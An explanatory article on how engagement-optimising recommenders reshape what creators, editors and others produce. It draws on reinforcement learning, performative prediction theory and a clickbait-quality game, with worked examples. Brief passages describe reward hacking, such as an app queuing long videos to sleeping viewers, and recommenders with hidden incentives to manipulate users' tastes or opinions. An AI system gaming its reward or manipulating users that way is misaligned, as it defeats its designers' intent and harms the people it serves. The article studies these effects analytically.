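# Exogenous feedback from recommender systems: how optimising for engagement changes what creators, editors and politicians produce

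## What is exogenous feedback, and how does a recommender cause it?

A recommender system is software that chooses and orders the items each user of a website or app sees, usually by predicting how that user will react to them. YouTube, Facebook and TikTok each run one. The people who supply the items (video makers, newsrooms, political parties) can see which of their work reaches an audience and may change what they make as a result. Exogenous feedback is the general name for this kind of response, in which using a learning system changes part of the world around it, and that change lies outside the designers' formal description of the system's task.

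Gilbert, Dean and colleagues introduced the term "exogenous feedback" in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022), a white paper from the University of California, Berkeley. They use the example of an imaginary video app. A video starts playing as soon as the user opens the app. She can swipe to skip it, and if she watches to the end, the next one plays. The software picks each video to maximise total watch time.

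The people who make the videos respond to what the app promotes. If a shocking claim in the first few seconds keeps viewers watching a little longer, the app shows such videos more often. A maker of quiet cooking videos might then see her audience shrink and try a shocking opening herself. If others do the same, a year later the app is choosing from videos unlike those it was trained on. Gilbert and colleagues raise the possibility that YouTube's recommendations push creators towards outrage and conspiracy in this way.

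### How a recommender works

*x algorithm*, the public description of the code behind the For You feed on X (formerly Twitter), covers the first four steps below. The last two are common to most recommenders.

1. The software collects candidate items. On X these are posts from accounts the user follows, plus posts that a search program finds in a worldwide pool.
2. A model predicts, for each candidate, how likely the user is to react in each of several ways, such as liking it or replying.
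3. The software multiplies each predicted probability by a weight and adds up the results.
4. It filters the candidates, sorts them by score and shows the top ones.
5. It logs what the user did.
6. Engineers retrain the model on the log, and the cycle starts again.

The score in step 3 is a plain weighted sum. For user u and item i,

score(u, i) = w₁p₁(u, i) + w₂p₂(u, i) + … + wₙpₙ(u, i),

where each p is the predicted probability of one reaction and each w is the weight that the designers attach to that reaction. Take some invented numbers. A like has weight 1 and a comment weight 5. A calm video with a 10% chance of a like and a 1% chance of a comment scores 0.15. A provocative one with a 6% chance of a like and a 4% chance of a comment scores 0.26 and goes on top, although fewer people will like it.

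This can happen without any engineer writing a rule that favours provocation. X's engineers report that they removed every hand-built feature and most rules of thumb from the feed, and rely instead on a model that learns from users' behaviour. Anything about a post that correlates with the rewarded reactions can then raise its score, even if nobody at the company has thought of it. A later edition of *x algorithm* lists some of the data that the software attaches to each candidate post, including engagement counts, language codes and brand-safety signals.

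Researchers knew well before 2022 that logging and retraining form a loop, in which a live system collects the clicks that later serve as its input. *Recommender Systems* (2023), a primer on the field, counts this as a major source of bias, because the system gets no data on items it did not show and its assumptions can go uncorrected. *Breaking Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems with Causal Inference* (2022) describes how the bias grows as the training set fills with data shaped by earlier recommendations, and offers a statistical correction. That loop runs between the software and its users, and would exist even if the catalogue never changed. Exogenous feedback changes the catalogue itself, as when a creator re-cuts a video, and reweighting the record of users' clicks does not reverse that change.

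### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

Gilbert and colleagues describe this in terms of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program improves by trial and error. This section uses a few of the field's terms and illustrates each with the video app.

An action is something the system can do, such as showing a particular video next. An observation is what the system records about the situation, such as which videos the user watched or skipped. The state is a summary of the situation that, together with the action, is enough to predict what comes next. The reward is the number the system is designed to increase, here the minutes watched. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions. The specification is the designer's choice of actions, observations, states and rewards.

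A designer could write the policy by hand, as in the white paper's example of a rule that shows recent videos on whatever topic the user most often watches to the end. Such a rule bores people and never shows them topics they would like but have not yet seen. With reinforcement learning, the designer instead specifies a reward, and the program searches for the policy that collects the most reward over time. That policy maximises the sum of γᵗrₜ over the steps t = 0 to H, where rₜ is the reward at step t, H is the planning horizon (how far ahead the system counts rewards), and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less.

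*Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations* (2022) gives the usual specification of a recommender: the state is the current user and that user's history with the system, the action is the recommended item, and the reward is the user's response. The specification includes the items the system can pick from but not the creators who make them, so it doesn't allow for creators changing what they make because of what the system picked earlier.

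### Control, behavioural and exogenous feedback

The white paper distinguishes three kinds of feedback by the channel that carries information, their effect on the dynamics (how the situation changes over time), and the element of the specification each affects.

| Feedback | Channel | Effect on the dynamics | Element of the specification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Control | Between the system and its environment | Reaction | Actions |
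| Behavioural | Between exploring new options and exploiting known ones | Evaluation | Rewards |
| Exogenous | Between the environment and the wider application domain | Drift | States and observations |

In control feedback, the system observes and then acts by a fixed rule. A thermostat repeatedly reads the temperature and turns the furnace on or off, and its rule stays the same however cold it gets. In the video app, when a user skips two football videos, the app follows its fixed rule and shows something else.

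In behavioural feedback, the system changes the rule itself based on results. A smart thermostat can learn from how steady the room's temperature has been and start the furnace sooner. The video app likewise revises its policy when a certain mix of topics keeps people watching. To learn this way, it must sometimes try a video whose appeal is still unknown, at the risk of losing some watch time, so the white paper places this feedback in the trade-off between exploring and exploiting.

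Exogenous feedback, or exo-feedback, occurs when the application domain changes in response to the deployed system. A thermostat that gives finer control over heating may alter what people regard as a comfortable home, and across many such homes this changes the electrical load of a town or region. *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, a blog post by Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022), extends this example. The people in the house dress differently, and other appliances draw more power because of the heat. These side effects count as feedback because they in turn influence the temperature that the thermostat measures.

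The table lists exogenous feedback under states and observations because that is where the designer decides what the system can observe. Lambert and colleagues give the example of a news recommender that its designers optimise for clicks. The specification treats the set of articles as part of a static environment. But editors want exposure, so they start writing clickbait headlines, which changes the set of articles.

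Exogenous feedback can be good or bad. Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, give a benign example in which Meta planned to release data on the performance of its chatbot BlenderBot 3 so that outside researchers could find ways to make later systems safer. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) classifies feedback loops differently, by the component of the decision-making pipeline they affect, and points out that in dynamical systems theory a loop can improve a system as well as harm it.

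### Why call it exogenous, if the system causes it?

The term "exogenous feedback" is easy to misunderstand, because most of the literature on changing data uses "exogenous" for causes that have nothing to do with the model. *Partially Performative Prediction* (2026) calls a shift endogenous when it results from the learner's own actions and exogenous when it comes from elsewhere, and models the relative strength of the two with a parameter between 0 and 1. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) makes the same distinction. Its example of an exogenous shift is an ageing population, which changes medical data whether or not a hospital uses a predictive model. By this usage, the shift that occurs when creators chase watch time is clearly endogenous, so "exogenous feedback" seems contradictory.

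The formal definition of a reinforcement-learning system covers control and behavioural feedback. Gilbert and colleagues call the creators' response exogenous because it falls outside that definition, whatever caused it. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* adds that the concept should direct attention to the cause of a shift in the data, which is the interaction between the deployed system and its surroundings, whereas "distribution shift" usually means only that the data have changed.

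*Causality in Bayesian Belief Networks* (2013), an older text on causal models, lends this some support. Whether a variable is exogenous, it argues, depends on where one draws the system's boundary, and a variable that is exogenous in a small system may become endogenous in a larger one. Creators are outside a boundary drawn around the app's model but inside one drawn around the app and its suppliers. But the same text defines an exogenous variable as one whose value is determined by something outside the system, and the video app's ranking partly determines what creators supply, so the objection still partly holds. It would be more exact to say that the designers treated the supply of content as exogenous and were wrong to do so. The term is still useful because it names that omission, but anyone who reads it alongside the statistical literature has to allow for the difference in meaning.

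### Retrained models, static models and the claim that it is unavoidable

Little of this depends on reinforcement learning in the strict sense. The white paper noted in 2022 that Twitter, YouTube, Facebook and Snapchat relied on supervised learning, in which a model learns from past examples to predict a label, such as whether a user will click. Gilbert and colleagues argue that such a model can show both behavioural and exogenous feedback once engineers retrain it on fresh data. They connect this problem with performative prediction, the mathematical study of models whose deployment changes the data they are meant to predict.

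They illustrate exogenous feedback with video thumbnails. At first, a famous face in the thumbnail predicts clicks very well. Once a recommender that relies on this is in use, makers of obviously poor videos put famous faces in their thumbnails too, and the faces stop predicting much. They say clicks as a whole followed the same course, with clickbait making them a worse sign of valuable content once predicted clicks came to dominate social media feeds.

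Creators can change their content in response to a model that is never retrained, or to the hand-written rule about favourite topics. Retraining determines how the system reacts to the changed content. The white paper makes the related point that drift in a program's surroundings is a greater worry in offline reinforcement learning, where the program learns from one fixed batch of past data and cannot learn from what happens after release.

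*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, which proposes documentation that designers keep updating after release, makes the strongest claim in this group of papers, that exogenous feedback is "fundamentally unavoidable in practice". If a system could predict how its domain will respond, its designers could in principle include that response in the specification, where it would count as control or behavioural feedback. But the system would need rich enough observations and a long enough planning horizon, and the authors doubt that anyone can supply them. An earlier workshop paper of the same title, by Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), describes the necessary observations as "extremely" rich and the horizon as "extremely" long.

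This is an argument, not a measurement, and it is narrower than it may seem, because designers can bring some of the creators' behaviour inside what the system models. The white paper mentions simulation research on recommenders that account for what keeps content providers, as well as users, on a platform. Such work undermines any claim that a particular response must always stay outside the model. It doesn't refute the general claim, because a system that models whether creators stay may still lack any description of what they will film next, or of the advertisers and rival platforms that respond to them. The white paper also warns that a longer horizon can itself open the system to new kinds of exogenous feedback.

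### Adaptation and selection

Content on a platform can change through adaptation, when the same creators make different things. The cook who adopts a shocking opening has adapted, and so has the editor who rewrites headlines for clicks. To adapt, creators must notice something about what does well, but they don't need to understand the ranking. Looking at the view counts of their last ten videos may be enough.

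What creators produce can also change through selection, as some creators leave and others stay. Those whose usual style suits the metric gain viewers and continue, while the others get discouraged or lose income and quit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a platform starts with 50 calm creators and 50 sensational ones, and nobody changes style. Each month, 10% of the calm creators quit because they lack an audience, compared with 4% of the sensational ones. After twelve months, about 14 calm creators and 31 sensational ones remain, so the sensational share has risen from half to more than two thirds.

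Selection can only work if ranking affects who stays, and there is some evidence that it does. *Feedback Shaping* (2021) describes a test at LinkedIn in which the feed gave weight to creators' need for responses from other users. The team reports significant gains on several creator-side measures and a rise in the number of creators who stayed active from week to week. The test aimed to keep creators in general, so it does not show that a feed tuned for engagement drives out any particular kind of creator.

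To tell the routes apart, a researcher has to follow individual creators over time. Creators are adapting if their own output shifts towards what the metric rewards, whereas the platform is selecting among them if the average shifts while each creator's output stays the same. Comparing all the videos from one year with all the videos from another cannot separate the two.

Neither route requires the software to have intentions or foresight. For example, a contextual bandit, a simple learning method common in targeted advertising, picks an item based on the current situation, observes the reward and updates its policy. It does not represent how its choice affects later situations, so it cannot plan to manipulate anyone. Gilbert and colleagues conclude in the white paper that, because the method leaves those effects out, they all become exogenous feedback.

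Exogenous feedback differs from user tampering, in which a recommender may manipulate a user's opinions as part of a policy that maximises long-term engagement (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021, *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems*). User tampering affects the audience. Exogenous feedback affects producers such as the cook, and a recommender can cause it without any such policy. If the system did plan for her response, that response would have to be part of its specification and would no longer be exogenous.

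### Four links that a claimed case must show

It is easy to tell a story in which an algorithm corrupts a profession, and harder to establish one. A full case of exogenous feedback from a recommender has to show four links:

- the ranking rewards some feature of the content;
- creators detect this, or the ranking selects among them by it;
- the content changes;
- the changed content alters what the system meets.

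The video app satisfies all four only because the example stipulates them, including that shocking openings hold viewers longer. On a real platform, knowing that the ranking optimises for watch time is not enough to establish which features increase a video's distribution. An investigator would have to compare how widely the ranking distributes otherwise similar videos with and without a shocking opening. The cook's shrinking audience is also weak evidence that she detected an effect of the ranking, since her viewers may have been on holiday. Her account of why she changed her style would help, as would records of which creators left the platform and how their audiences had been changing before they left.

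The change in content may have causes other than the ranking. Shocking openings might become more common because of an election, or because creators copy a fashion from television. These would be exogenous shifts in the ordinary statistical sense, and on a chart of the app's videos they could look exactly like a response to the ranking. Counting such openings before and after is therefore not enough to show that the ranking caused the change. The investigator needs creators who did not face the same ranking, or a date when the ranking changed but these other influences did not.

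The last link requires enough of the new videos to return to the app's own pool of candidates to matter. One sign of this would be that a model that once predicted watch time well from a video's first seconds now overestimates it, because viewers have grown tired of the trick. If the cook posts her new openings only on another site, the feedback loop is incomplete because the change in her work doesn't reach the app's data.

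## How does it differ from ordinary data drift, and does retraining catch up?

Engineers will probably first notice exogenous feedback when the model's predictions of watch time or clicks become less accurate. Many other things cause the same symptom, and engineers usually respond to all of them by retraining the model on recent data. This works well if the data then stay stable, but if creators respond to the new model as they did to the old one, retraining may only start another round of changes in what they produce.

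### Shifts with an outside cause, and changes in taste

Suppose a pandemic closes offices, and people who used to watch comedy in the evening start watching home workouts at eleven in the morning. A recommender trained on last year's data will predict their behaviour badly. This is distribution shift, but the ranking did not cause it, since viewers would have turned to workouts whichever model the platform had deployed. Retraining deals with it, because people's new habits do not depend on the new model. In exogenous feedback, the ranking does cause the change. The cook in the video app would have had no reason to film a shocking opening if the ranking had given such openings no advantage.

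In practice, outside events and the recommender act together. Fitness instructors may post more workouts both because people are at home and because the recommender is promoting workouts. Gilbert and colleagues allow for this in their white paper, where they write that the shifts may come from political or economic conditions that interact with the system.

Recommendations can also change what users like. Suppose the app shows chess videos to someone who has never played, and she becomes a fan. The recommender has shifted the data, but no creator has done anything differently. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) proposes the term "auto-induced distributional shift" for any shift caused by an algorithm's own predictions or behaviour. It considers a recommender scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Such a system can improve its score by predicting better,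 as its designers intend, or by making its users easier to predict. The paper calls the incentive to change users "hidden" while the system behaves as if that incentive were absent, and warns that a change to the learning algorithm or the training regime can lead the system to act on it.

By that definition, a catalogue full of sensational videos is also an auto-induced shift, so the term covers exogenous feedback from creators as well as changes in taste. Changes in taste can in turn count as exogenous feedback, because a specification that treats users' tastes as fixed leaves out the new chess fan just as it leaves out the creators. Those changes then affect what creators make, since somebody will start a chess channel once the app has made enough chess fans.

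### Reward hacking and Goodhart's law

In reward hacking, a system collects its reward in a way that its designers did not want. Gilbert and colleagues give the example of a program that is supposed to get through a maze and is rewarded for getting closer to the goal. It learns to go around the maze instead. Similarly, the video app might learn to queue three-hour videos after midnight because people who have fallen asleep do not skip them. Watch time would rise without anyone watching, and the app would be using only videos that were already in its catalogue.

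Engineers can look for reward hacking by running an ablation study on a fixed set of videos, removing one component of the reward at a time to see how the policy changes. The same study would miss exogenous feedback, because creators cannot respond to a ranking that never reaches them. But reward hacking may well lead to exogenous feedback, as the white paper points out. If the app favoured three-hour videos, for example, creators would soon start padding their work.

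Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is the closest of these ideas to exogenous feedback. The white paper lists it as the main risk connected with exogenous feedback, and describes it as the way an attempt to control a metric may backfire once other people learn to respond strategically. The famous faces that creators put in thumbnails are an example of both. The two differ in that Goodhart's law is about a metric losing its value, while exogenous feedback is about the world around a system changing. If many people watch with the sound off, ranking by watch time will encourage creators to add subtitles, which changes the videos but leaves watch time as good a sign of value as it was before. A metric can also be ruined without any creator changing anything, for example when a manager whose bonus depends on views tells his staff to count a view after one second instead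 of ten.

Designers sometimes try to bring strategic responses inside the system by training several learning programs together, so that each adapts to the others. This turns what would have been exogenous feedback into behavioural feedback. The white paper describes this approach as promising but also dangerous, because the programs may react to one another faster than a regulator can intervene. It cites the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms reacted to each other's trades and briefly caused a trillion-dollar loss.

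### The sleep-reminder experiment

A large field experiment in China may be an example of behavioural feedback, in which a system changes its own rule because of the results it gets. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (Luo, Yao and Zhang, 2026) studies a campaign on a short-video platform with more than 400 million daily users. Twenty-eight celebrities recorded videos telling viewers it was late and time to sleep. From 29 April to 6 May 2022, the platform raised the ranking score of these videos between 1 a.m. and 5 a.m. for a random 10% of its users. Each user got at most one boosted reminder. The researchers compared 100,000 users from this group with 100,000 from the rest.

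The campaign had the opposite of its intended effect. During the campaign week, the treated group used the app 14.75% more at night than the control group and 2.18% more overall, even though only 18% of the treated group had received a reminder. The difference in overall use stayed at around 0.8 to 1% for six weeks and then faded. In the eighth week after the campaign, night use was still 3.6% higher.

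Luo and colleagues explain this as "forced exploration". On their account, the recommender had underestimated how much some users liked celebrity entertainment, so it rarely showed them any and collected little data that could correct the estimate. The reminders supplied that data, and the recommender changed its policy. The researchers infer this change from users' feeds because they did not observe the update itself. After the campaign, the treated users' feeds contained a larger share of games, anime and sport, which had tended to appear alongside celebrity videos beforehand.

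The main rival explanation is that the celebrities acted as advertising. Users became more likely to play the videos they were shown, but the increase was not significantly related to how close a category was to celebrity entertainment, as it should have been if advertising were the cause. Live-stream viewing, which the feed's recommender does not control, did not change. The researchers conclude that advertising alone is unlikely to explain the results, but accept that they cannot rule it out. Their model also predicts the largest change among users who had previously seen a moderate amount of celebrity content. The estimates are largest for this group, but the differences from the other groups are not statistically significant.

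The feedback is also hard to classify. A recommender with a fixed rule will show more games to someone who has just watched more games, because that person's viewing history has changed. This would be control feedback, like the thermostat's. Feeds that change and stay changed are therefore consistent with an updated model, an unchanged model applied to a new history, or both. Luo and colleagues did not study what creators made, so their experiment provides no evidence about exogenous feedback.

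### Strategic classification

Computer scientists already had a mathematical model of gaming before anyone wrote of exogenous feedback. Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues (2015), in *Strategic Classification*, describe a game between two players, whom they call Jury and Contestant. Jury announces a classifier, which is a rule for accepting or rejecting people on the basis of their features. Contestant has true features x but may present altered features x′ at some cost, and chooses the x′ that maximises

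f(x′) − c(x, x′),

where f(x′) is the classifier's verdict on the altered features and c(x, x′) is the cost of the alteration. Jury wants verdicts that are right for the original x, given that Contestant will respond in this way. It therefore helps to rely on features that are expensive to fake. For general cost functions, Hardt and colleagues show that even finding a classifier close to the best one is NP-hard, meaning that no known method does it efficiently in every case.

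A creator choosing a thumbnail is in much the same position as Contestant. But Jury only has to classify Contestant correctly despite the changes, whereas a recommender also shows the altered item to its users. Even if a ranking correctly identified the cook's new videos as ordinary cooking videos with a shocking opening, viewers would still see the shocking opening.

### Performative prediction

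*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) sets out a more general theory that covers any way a model can affect its own data, including strategic classification as a special case. The theory needs only a few definitions, given here in the notation of Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's (2023) survey.

A list of numbers θ (theta) describes the model, for example the weights in a ranking formula. Ordinary machine learning assumes that the data come from one fixed distribution D. Here the distribution depends on the model, and D(θ) stands for the data that appear once the platform has deployed model θ. Risk(θ, D) is the average loss, or error, of model θ on data from D. The performative risk of a model is its risk on the data that it brings about itself:

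PR(θ) = Risk(θ, D(θ)).

A model that changes its own data can be the right one in two senses. A performatively stable model has the lowest risk of any model on the data it produces, so retraining on those data gives the same model back. A performatively optimal model has the lowest performative risk, which is the risk of each model on the data that it would itself produce. By that measure, the optimal model is never worse than a stable one and may be better.

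Stability is much easier to check than optimality. The engineer collects current data, finds the best model for them and compares it with the one in use. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner liken a stable model to an echo chamber, because nothing in its data challenges it. To check optimality, the engineer would also need to know how other models would do after deployment, which current data generally don't reveal. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* (2022) adds that all earlier methods for finding an optimal model relied on strong assumptions about how people respond.

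Retraining is a search for a stable model. At each round, the platform deploys the model that did best on the previous round's data. Perdomo and colleagues proved that this converges to a single stable model if

ε < γ/β.

Each symbol measures a rate of change:

- ε (epsilon) is the sensitivity of the data to the model. If two models differ by an amount d, the data they produce differ by at most ε times d. The theory measures the difference between two sets of data by the Wasserstein distance, which is the smallest average distance that one would have to move the points of one set to turn it into the other.
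- γ (gamma) measures how sharply the loss curves upwards as the model moves away from the best one. A large γ means that the data pin down the best model firmly.
- β (beta) limits how fast the slope of the loss, as a function of θ, can change when a data point changes. A large β means that a small change in the data can move the best model a long way.

The proof compares two models before and after one round of retraining. If they start a distance d apart, their data differ by at most εd, so the models that the platform would train on those data differ by at most (εβ/γ)d. If εβ/γ is less than 1, every round therefore brings the two closer together, and it multiplies the distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ. Without this condition, or without the assumptions on the loss that γ and β express, convergence is no longer guaranteed.

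### A worked example

This example uses invented numbers to illustrate the theory. A ranker puts a weight θ on some cue, such as a face in the thumbnail. Its objective is θz − θ²/2, where z is the cue's average value as a sign of a good video, and θ²/2 is a penalty for relying on a single cue. For any given z, the best weight is θ = z. Before deployment, z is 1. Creators then exploit the cue in proportion to its weight, so its value falls to z = 1 − 0.5θ.

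| Round | Weight θ | Payoff predicted from old data | Value of cue after creators respond | Actual payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.13 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.28 | 0.63 | 0.19 |
| 4 | 0.625 | 0.20 | 0.69 | 0.23 |
| Limit | 0.667 | 0.22 | 0.67 | 0.22 |

The engineers expect a payoff of 0.5 from the first model and get nothing. Retraining then moves the weight up and down in smaller and smaller steps towards the stable model's weight of 2/3, where prediction and result agree.

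The weight that retraining settles on is not optimal. Substituting the creators' response into the payoff gives θ(1 − 0.5θ) − θ²/2 = θ − θ², which is largest at θ = 0.5, with a payoff of 0.25. Retraining reaches this weight in round 2 but then moves away from it. With θ at 0.5, creators do less to exploit the cue, so the cue looks more valuable and raising the weight to 0.75 looks like an improvement. Retraining cannot take into account that the low weight is what makes the cue valuable.

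Hardt and Mendler-Dünner describe the difference as one between learning, which means fitting the current data well, and steering, which means moving the data to where a better result is possible. Suppose the ranker lowers its weight from the stable value of 2/3 to 0.5. On the current data, the payoff falls from 0.222 to 0.208. Once creators respond, it rises to 0.25. Here steering benefits everyone who dislikes misleading thumbnails, but a platform could use the same power to push its users towards whatever suits its own objectives.

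In this example γ and β are both 1 and ε is the strength of the creators' response, so the theorem requires that strength to be below 1. At 0.5, the distance to the stable weight halves each round, as the theorem predicts. If creators respond three times as strongly, so that z = 1 − 1.5θ, a stable weight still exists at 0.4, but retraining from θ = 1 gives −0.5, then 1.75, then −1.625, moving further away each time. If the engineers only allow weights between 0 and 1, the ranker alternates forever between giving the cue full weight and giving it none.

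### When creators respond slowly

The basic theory assumes that the data depend only on the current model, not on how long it has been in use or which models came before it. But creators need time to notice a change and re-cut their videos. According to *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026), Brown, Hod and Kalemaj were the first to study the "stateful" case, in which the data also depend on earlier models. The paper mentions music platforms as an example.

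Suppose the cue's value in the worked example responds slowly, moving only a quarter of the way towards its final value in each round. With the weaker response of 0.5 and a weight of 1, the value after one round is 0.875 and the payoff is 0.375, modestly below the 0.5 the engineers expected. If they leave the model in place, the payoff keeps falling towards 0.

Slow adaptation by creators can also make retraining more stable. If the response is the stronger 1.5 and engineers retrain after every quarter-step, the weight goes from 1 to 0.625, 0.48 and 0.43, and settles at 0.4. Retraining failed with the same creators when they adapted fully between rounds, so the time between deployments matters as well as the strength of the response. *Stochastic Optimization for Performative Prediction*, by Mendler-Dünner, Perdomo and colleagues, makes a related distinction between updating a model's parameters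 and deploying the new model. Only deployment shifts the data, so engineers can recalculate a weight as often as they like without creators responding.

If data can depend on the whole history in any way, there may be no single stable model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* therefore calls a sequence of models stable if no fixed model would have had a lower loss on the data that the sequence produced. This assurance is weaker than it sounds, because the comparison does not account for the different things creators would have made if the platform had used the fixed model throughout.

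### Can engineers make retraining settle?

An easy remedy is to change the model less at each retraining. *When Predictions Shape Reality* describes a variant of retraining that adds a penalty to prevent large jumps between successive models. In the worked example with the stronger response, a ranker that moves only halfway to the newly calculated weight each time goes from 1 to 0.25, 0.44 and 0.39, and settles at the stable weight of 0.4. Its payoff there is 0.08, compared with 0.125 at the optimal weight of 0.25.

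Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, goes further and asks what retraining finds when a model's influence on its data is strong. He assumes that the average outcome for an item, once the platform has deployed a model with prediction h, is

αf* + bh.

In his main example, the outcome is the time a visitor spends on a video. The stable signal f* is a property that does not depend on the model, such as the video's quality, and α is its strength. The number b measures how much the prediction influences the outcome. (Hardt calls it β, but that letter already has another meaning here.) It is positive when predictions are self-fulfilling, as when the platform displays a video prominently because it expects people to watch it. Creators who exploit a cue make b negative. The worked example fits the formula with αf* = 1 and b = −0.5.

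Retraining by least squares, with a penalty δ on large predictions, then gives

new prediction = (αf* + b × old prediction)/(1 + δ).

With a penalty of δ, retraining converges whenever b lies between −(1 + δ) and 1 + δ, so a large enough penalty makes it converge however strong the feedback is. The predictions it converges to are proportional to f*. With the stronger response in the worked example, b is −1.5, so any penalty above 0.5 is enough. A penalty of exactly 1.5 takes the ranker to the optimal weight of 0.25, but the engineers would have to know the strength of the response to choose it.

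Hardt shows that the engineers can calculate the strength of the creators' response from three consecutive models. In the table, the weight first changes by −0.5 and then by +0.25. Dividing the second change by the first gives a response strength of −0.5 after only two retrainings. The engineers could then set the weight directly to its stable or optimal value. Hardt notes that if the signal or the response drifts over time, the ratio no longer isolates the response.

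Hardt's result is reassuring about retraining, but it depends heavily on b being the same for every item. Suppose two videos have stable signals of 1 and 0.8 (again, invented numbers), and prominence has no effect on the better one (b = 0) while the other has b = 0.5. Without a penalty, retraining settles on predictions of 1 and 1.6. Both are accurate, but the worse video ranks first. Hardt's formula for varying effects allows for this, since the stable prediction then need not be proportional to quality.

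### What real platforms may violate

The convergence theorem requires a loss with a single, well-defined minimum. The neural networks that large platforms use for ranking generally do not have such a loss, so the theorem's guarantee does not automatically apply to them. The theorem also requires the data to change gradually with the model, but creators may respond abruptly. If a platform pays only those whose videos pass a certain number of views, a small change in the model's weights could push many of them below that threshold at once, and they might all change their style in the same month.

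The theory also usually assumes that the platform sees the outcome for every item. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, study the case where outcomes are seen only for the cases the model accepts, as a bank sees repayments only on the loans it grants. They show that retraining on these cases can give misleading results and undermine the guarantee of convergence. Recommenders have the same gap in their data, because nobody watches a video that the ranking never shows. If the cook returned to her quiet openings after the model had learned to rank them low, the platform might never collect the evidence that viewers wanted them back.

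The worked example optimistically assumes that she returns and that the cue recovers as soon as the ranker lowers its weight. On a real platform, some of the calm creators will have quit by then, and those who learned to make misleading thumbnails will still know how. Lowering the weight from 1 to 0.5 might therefore leave the cue's value at 0.5 instead of restoring it to 0.75, and an engineer who had estimated the response while the weight was rising would mispredict the effect of lowering it.

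A platform that met all these conditions would still have a guarantee only about the loss it chose. If that loss measures errors in predicting watch time, a stable model may predict watch time very accurately even if the videos are bad. *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity* points out that a designer can choose a loss that favours good outcomes over accurate forecasts, but someone then has to define and measure good outcomes.

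Finally, D(θ) describes the creators' combined response to the model, but not how each of them decides. A creator considering a shocking opening has to think about the ranking and her rivals, since the opening is worth less if everyone else already has one.

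## Why would creators make clickbait even when quality also pays?

A platform that ranks by engagement rewards creators for both quality and clickbait, because both attract clicks. In *Clickbait vs. Quality*, Immorlica, Jagadeesan and Lucier (2024) model creators who can use both in the same video. They find that creators who invest in quality also have a reason to add clickbait, because viewers will put up with more of it in a good video.

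Their model is a game in the mathematical sense, meaning that each player's best choice depends on what the others do. They use it to work out the creators' combined response from what each would gain or lose.

### The game

Each video has a quality, q, which measures the effort that makes it better for the user, and a gaming level, g, which measures the effort that raises engagement but makes the video worse for the user. For the cook, quality might be a carefully tested recipe, and gaming might be the shocking opening.

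Immorlica and colleagues give examples from real platforms. On Twitter, a writer can gain retweets by checking facts, which takes time, or by adding a few offensive words. On TikTok, a creator can increase watch time with more substantive material, or with tricks that keep people watching after they stop enjoying it. "Quality" has a narrow meaning here, so a video of a well-tested recipe still has high quality even if everyone hates it because of its unbearable opening.

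The simplest version of the model uses three linear formulas:

- user's utility = q − g/t + α
- engagement = q + g
- creator's cost = q + γg

The user's tolerance of gaming is t, so a large t means that gaming bothers the user little. The number α is the value to the user of a video made with no effort, measured against whatever else the user could be doing, which counts as 0. The effort that gaming takes relative to quality is γ, which is at least 0 and less than 1, so gaming always takes less effort than quality to gain a unit of engagement from someone who will watch anyway. (Neither α nor γ has its earlier meaning.)

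The game has four stages:

1. All the creators choose their q and g at the same time, and each makes one video.
2. A user arrives, whose tolerance the creators could not know in advance.
3. The platform sets aside any video that would give this user negative utility and recommends the one with the most engagement among the rest. It breaks ties at random.
4. The user watches the recommended video if its utility is at least 0, and otherwise leaves.

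A creator receives 1 if the platform recommends her video and nothing otherwise, but she bears the cost either way. Immorlica and colleagues look for an equilibrium, a state in which no creator can gain by changing her video while the others keep theirs.

### Two creators and one kind of user

Suppose there are two creators, all users have the same tolerance t, and α is 0.

A creator will trade quality for gaming until the user is indifferent between watching and leaving. As long as the user's utility from a video is above 0, the creator can remove a little quality and add the same amount of gaming. Engagement stays the same, her cost falls, and the user still watches. The user becomes indifferent when g = tq, so each unit of quality comes with t units of gaming.

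The second step is to find how much quality she will choose. With g = tq, her cost is (1 + γt)q and her engagement is (1 + t)q, so whoever has the higher quality wins. No fixed choice can be an equilibrium, because a rival who knew it could win by doing very slightly more. The creators must be unpredictable. Let F(q) be the probability that the rival's quality is below q. A creator who chooses q then expects to gain

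F(q) − (1 + γt)q.

A creator will vary her choice only among options that are equally good for her. Making no effort is one of these options and gains her nothing, so the others must also gain her nothing on average. This means the probability that her quality is at most q is F(q) = (1 + γt)q, so each creator's quality is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1/(1 + γt).

The last step is to find what the user watches. The higher of two such random numbers is, on average, two thirds of the maximum, so the average quality consumed is

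2/(3(1 + γt)).

If the platform could rank by quality instead, creators wouldn't use gaming, because it would cost money and bring no benefit. A video would cost q, and F(q) would equal q. The average quality consumed would be 2/3, and the user would keep all the benefit. If the platform chose at random among acceptable videos, creators would put no effort into quality or gaming. The table gives the averages for t = 1.

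| Ranking | Quality consumed | Gaming consumed | Engagement | User's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| By engagement, γ = 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0 |
| By engagement, γ = 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.89 | 0 |
| By quality | 0.67 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| Random | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

When gaming is free for creators, users watch videos of the same quality under both engagement ranking and quality ranking. But under engagement ranking, the gaming cancels out all the benefit users get from that quality.

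These results agree with the general formula that Immorlica and colleagues derive. With P creators and α of at least 0, the probability that a creator's quality is at most q is

(q + γt(q + α))^(1/(P − 1)),

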